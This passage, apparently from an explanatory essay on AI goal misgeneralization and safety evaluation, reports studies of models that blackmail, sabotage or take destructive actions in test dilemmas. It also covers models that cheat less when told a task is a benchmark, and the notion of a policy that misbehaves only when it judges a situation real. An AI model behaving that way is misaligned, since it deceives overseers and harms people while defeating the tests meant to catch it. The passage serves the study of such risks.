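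Langosco and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness on artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed both to trajectories that went to the goal's old location and to those that reached the correct goal. Trajectories that imitated a policy lost after an unfamiliar start got about 7%. The measure therefore detects competence, but we still need the reward to tell whether the goal is right. The measure also requires a prior over possible goals, which is hard to specify, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

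Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. The CoinRun network included a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. This correctly suggests that the coin was not the goal. But when the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and the policy kept running past it, so anyone relying on the critic would have wrongly predicted where the policy would go.

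Shah and colleagues expect evidence from a model's internals to be most useful when its computations encode the knowledge that its actions are unintended, though they warn that a deceptive model might also learn to deceive the tools that examine it. Anthropic reported such evidence for its model Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. The company's analysis of internal states indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This is evidence that ignorance does not explain the actions, and a count of them could not provide it.

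### Whether alignment training carries over

Language models can also behave identically in training and differently afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a model spec, which describes how a model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed.

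In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained versions of the model on different data.

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
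|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two versions did equally well on the dilemmas, but the one trained on giving advice did better on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so low error on one set of tests was a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

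The quality of the reasoning in the training data mattered greatly. The researchers had a model rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Gains like these persisted through later reinforcement learning.

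Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame the original failures on gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required the model to use tools on its own. The model was competent enough to carry out blackmail, so this looks more like goal misgeneralization than lost competence, although we can't tell from the rates what goal it had learned. The researchers worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

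### Models that recognise tests

When a developer uses safety tests to predict behaviour in real use, the tests are the source and real use is the target. A model that can tell them apart is a domain classifier. Suppose it classifies 95% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests. A policy that misbehaves only on tasks it classifies as real will misbehave in 5% of tests and 95% of real tasks. If H contains this policy and one that always behaves well, half the divergence is at least 0.9. The model may not behave this way, but a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

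If a model also took 95% of real tasks to be tests, it would behave the same in both domains under this policy. A high rate of suspicion during tests therefore does not by itself show that the model can tell tests from real use.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives such a rate for automated audits, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's behaviour changed.

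*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one such estimate from a small experiment. It used a task that offers an opportunity to cheat, and tested the effect of adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 as well.

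peralice calls the finding very tentative, and it concerns a single task with an unusually explicit cue. Both rates also come from tests, so neither is the rate in real use. But if a developer's tests resembled the version with the extra line and real use resembled the version without it, the tests would underestimate cheating almost fivefold.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that test recognition limits what its alignment evaluations show about generalization. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of a test, so reading what a model writes will miss some cases.

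Monitoring real use requires no extrapolation from tests, because the data come from the target distribution itself. OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Such monitoring can miss misbehaviour, and it covers only situations that have already occurred. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.
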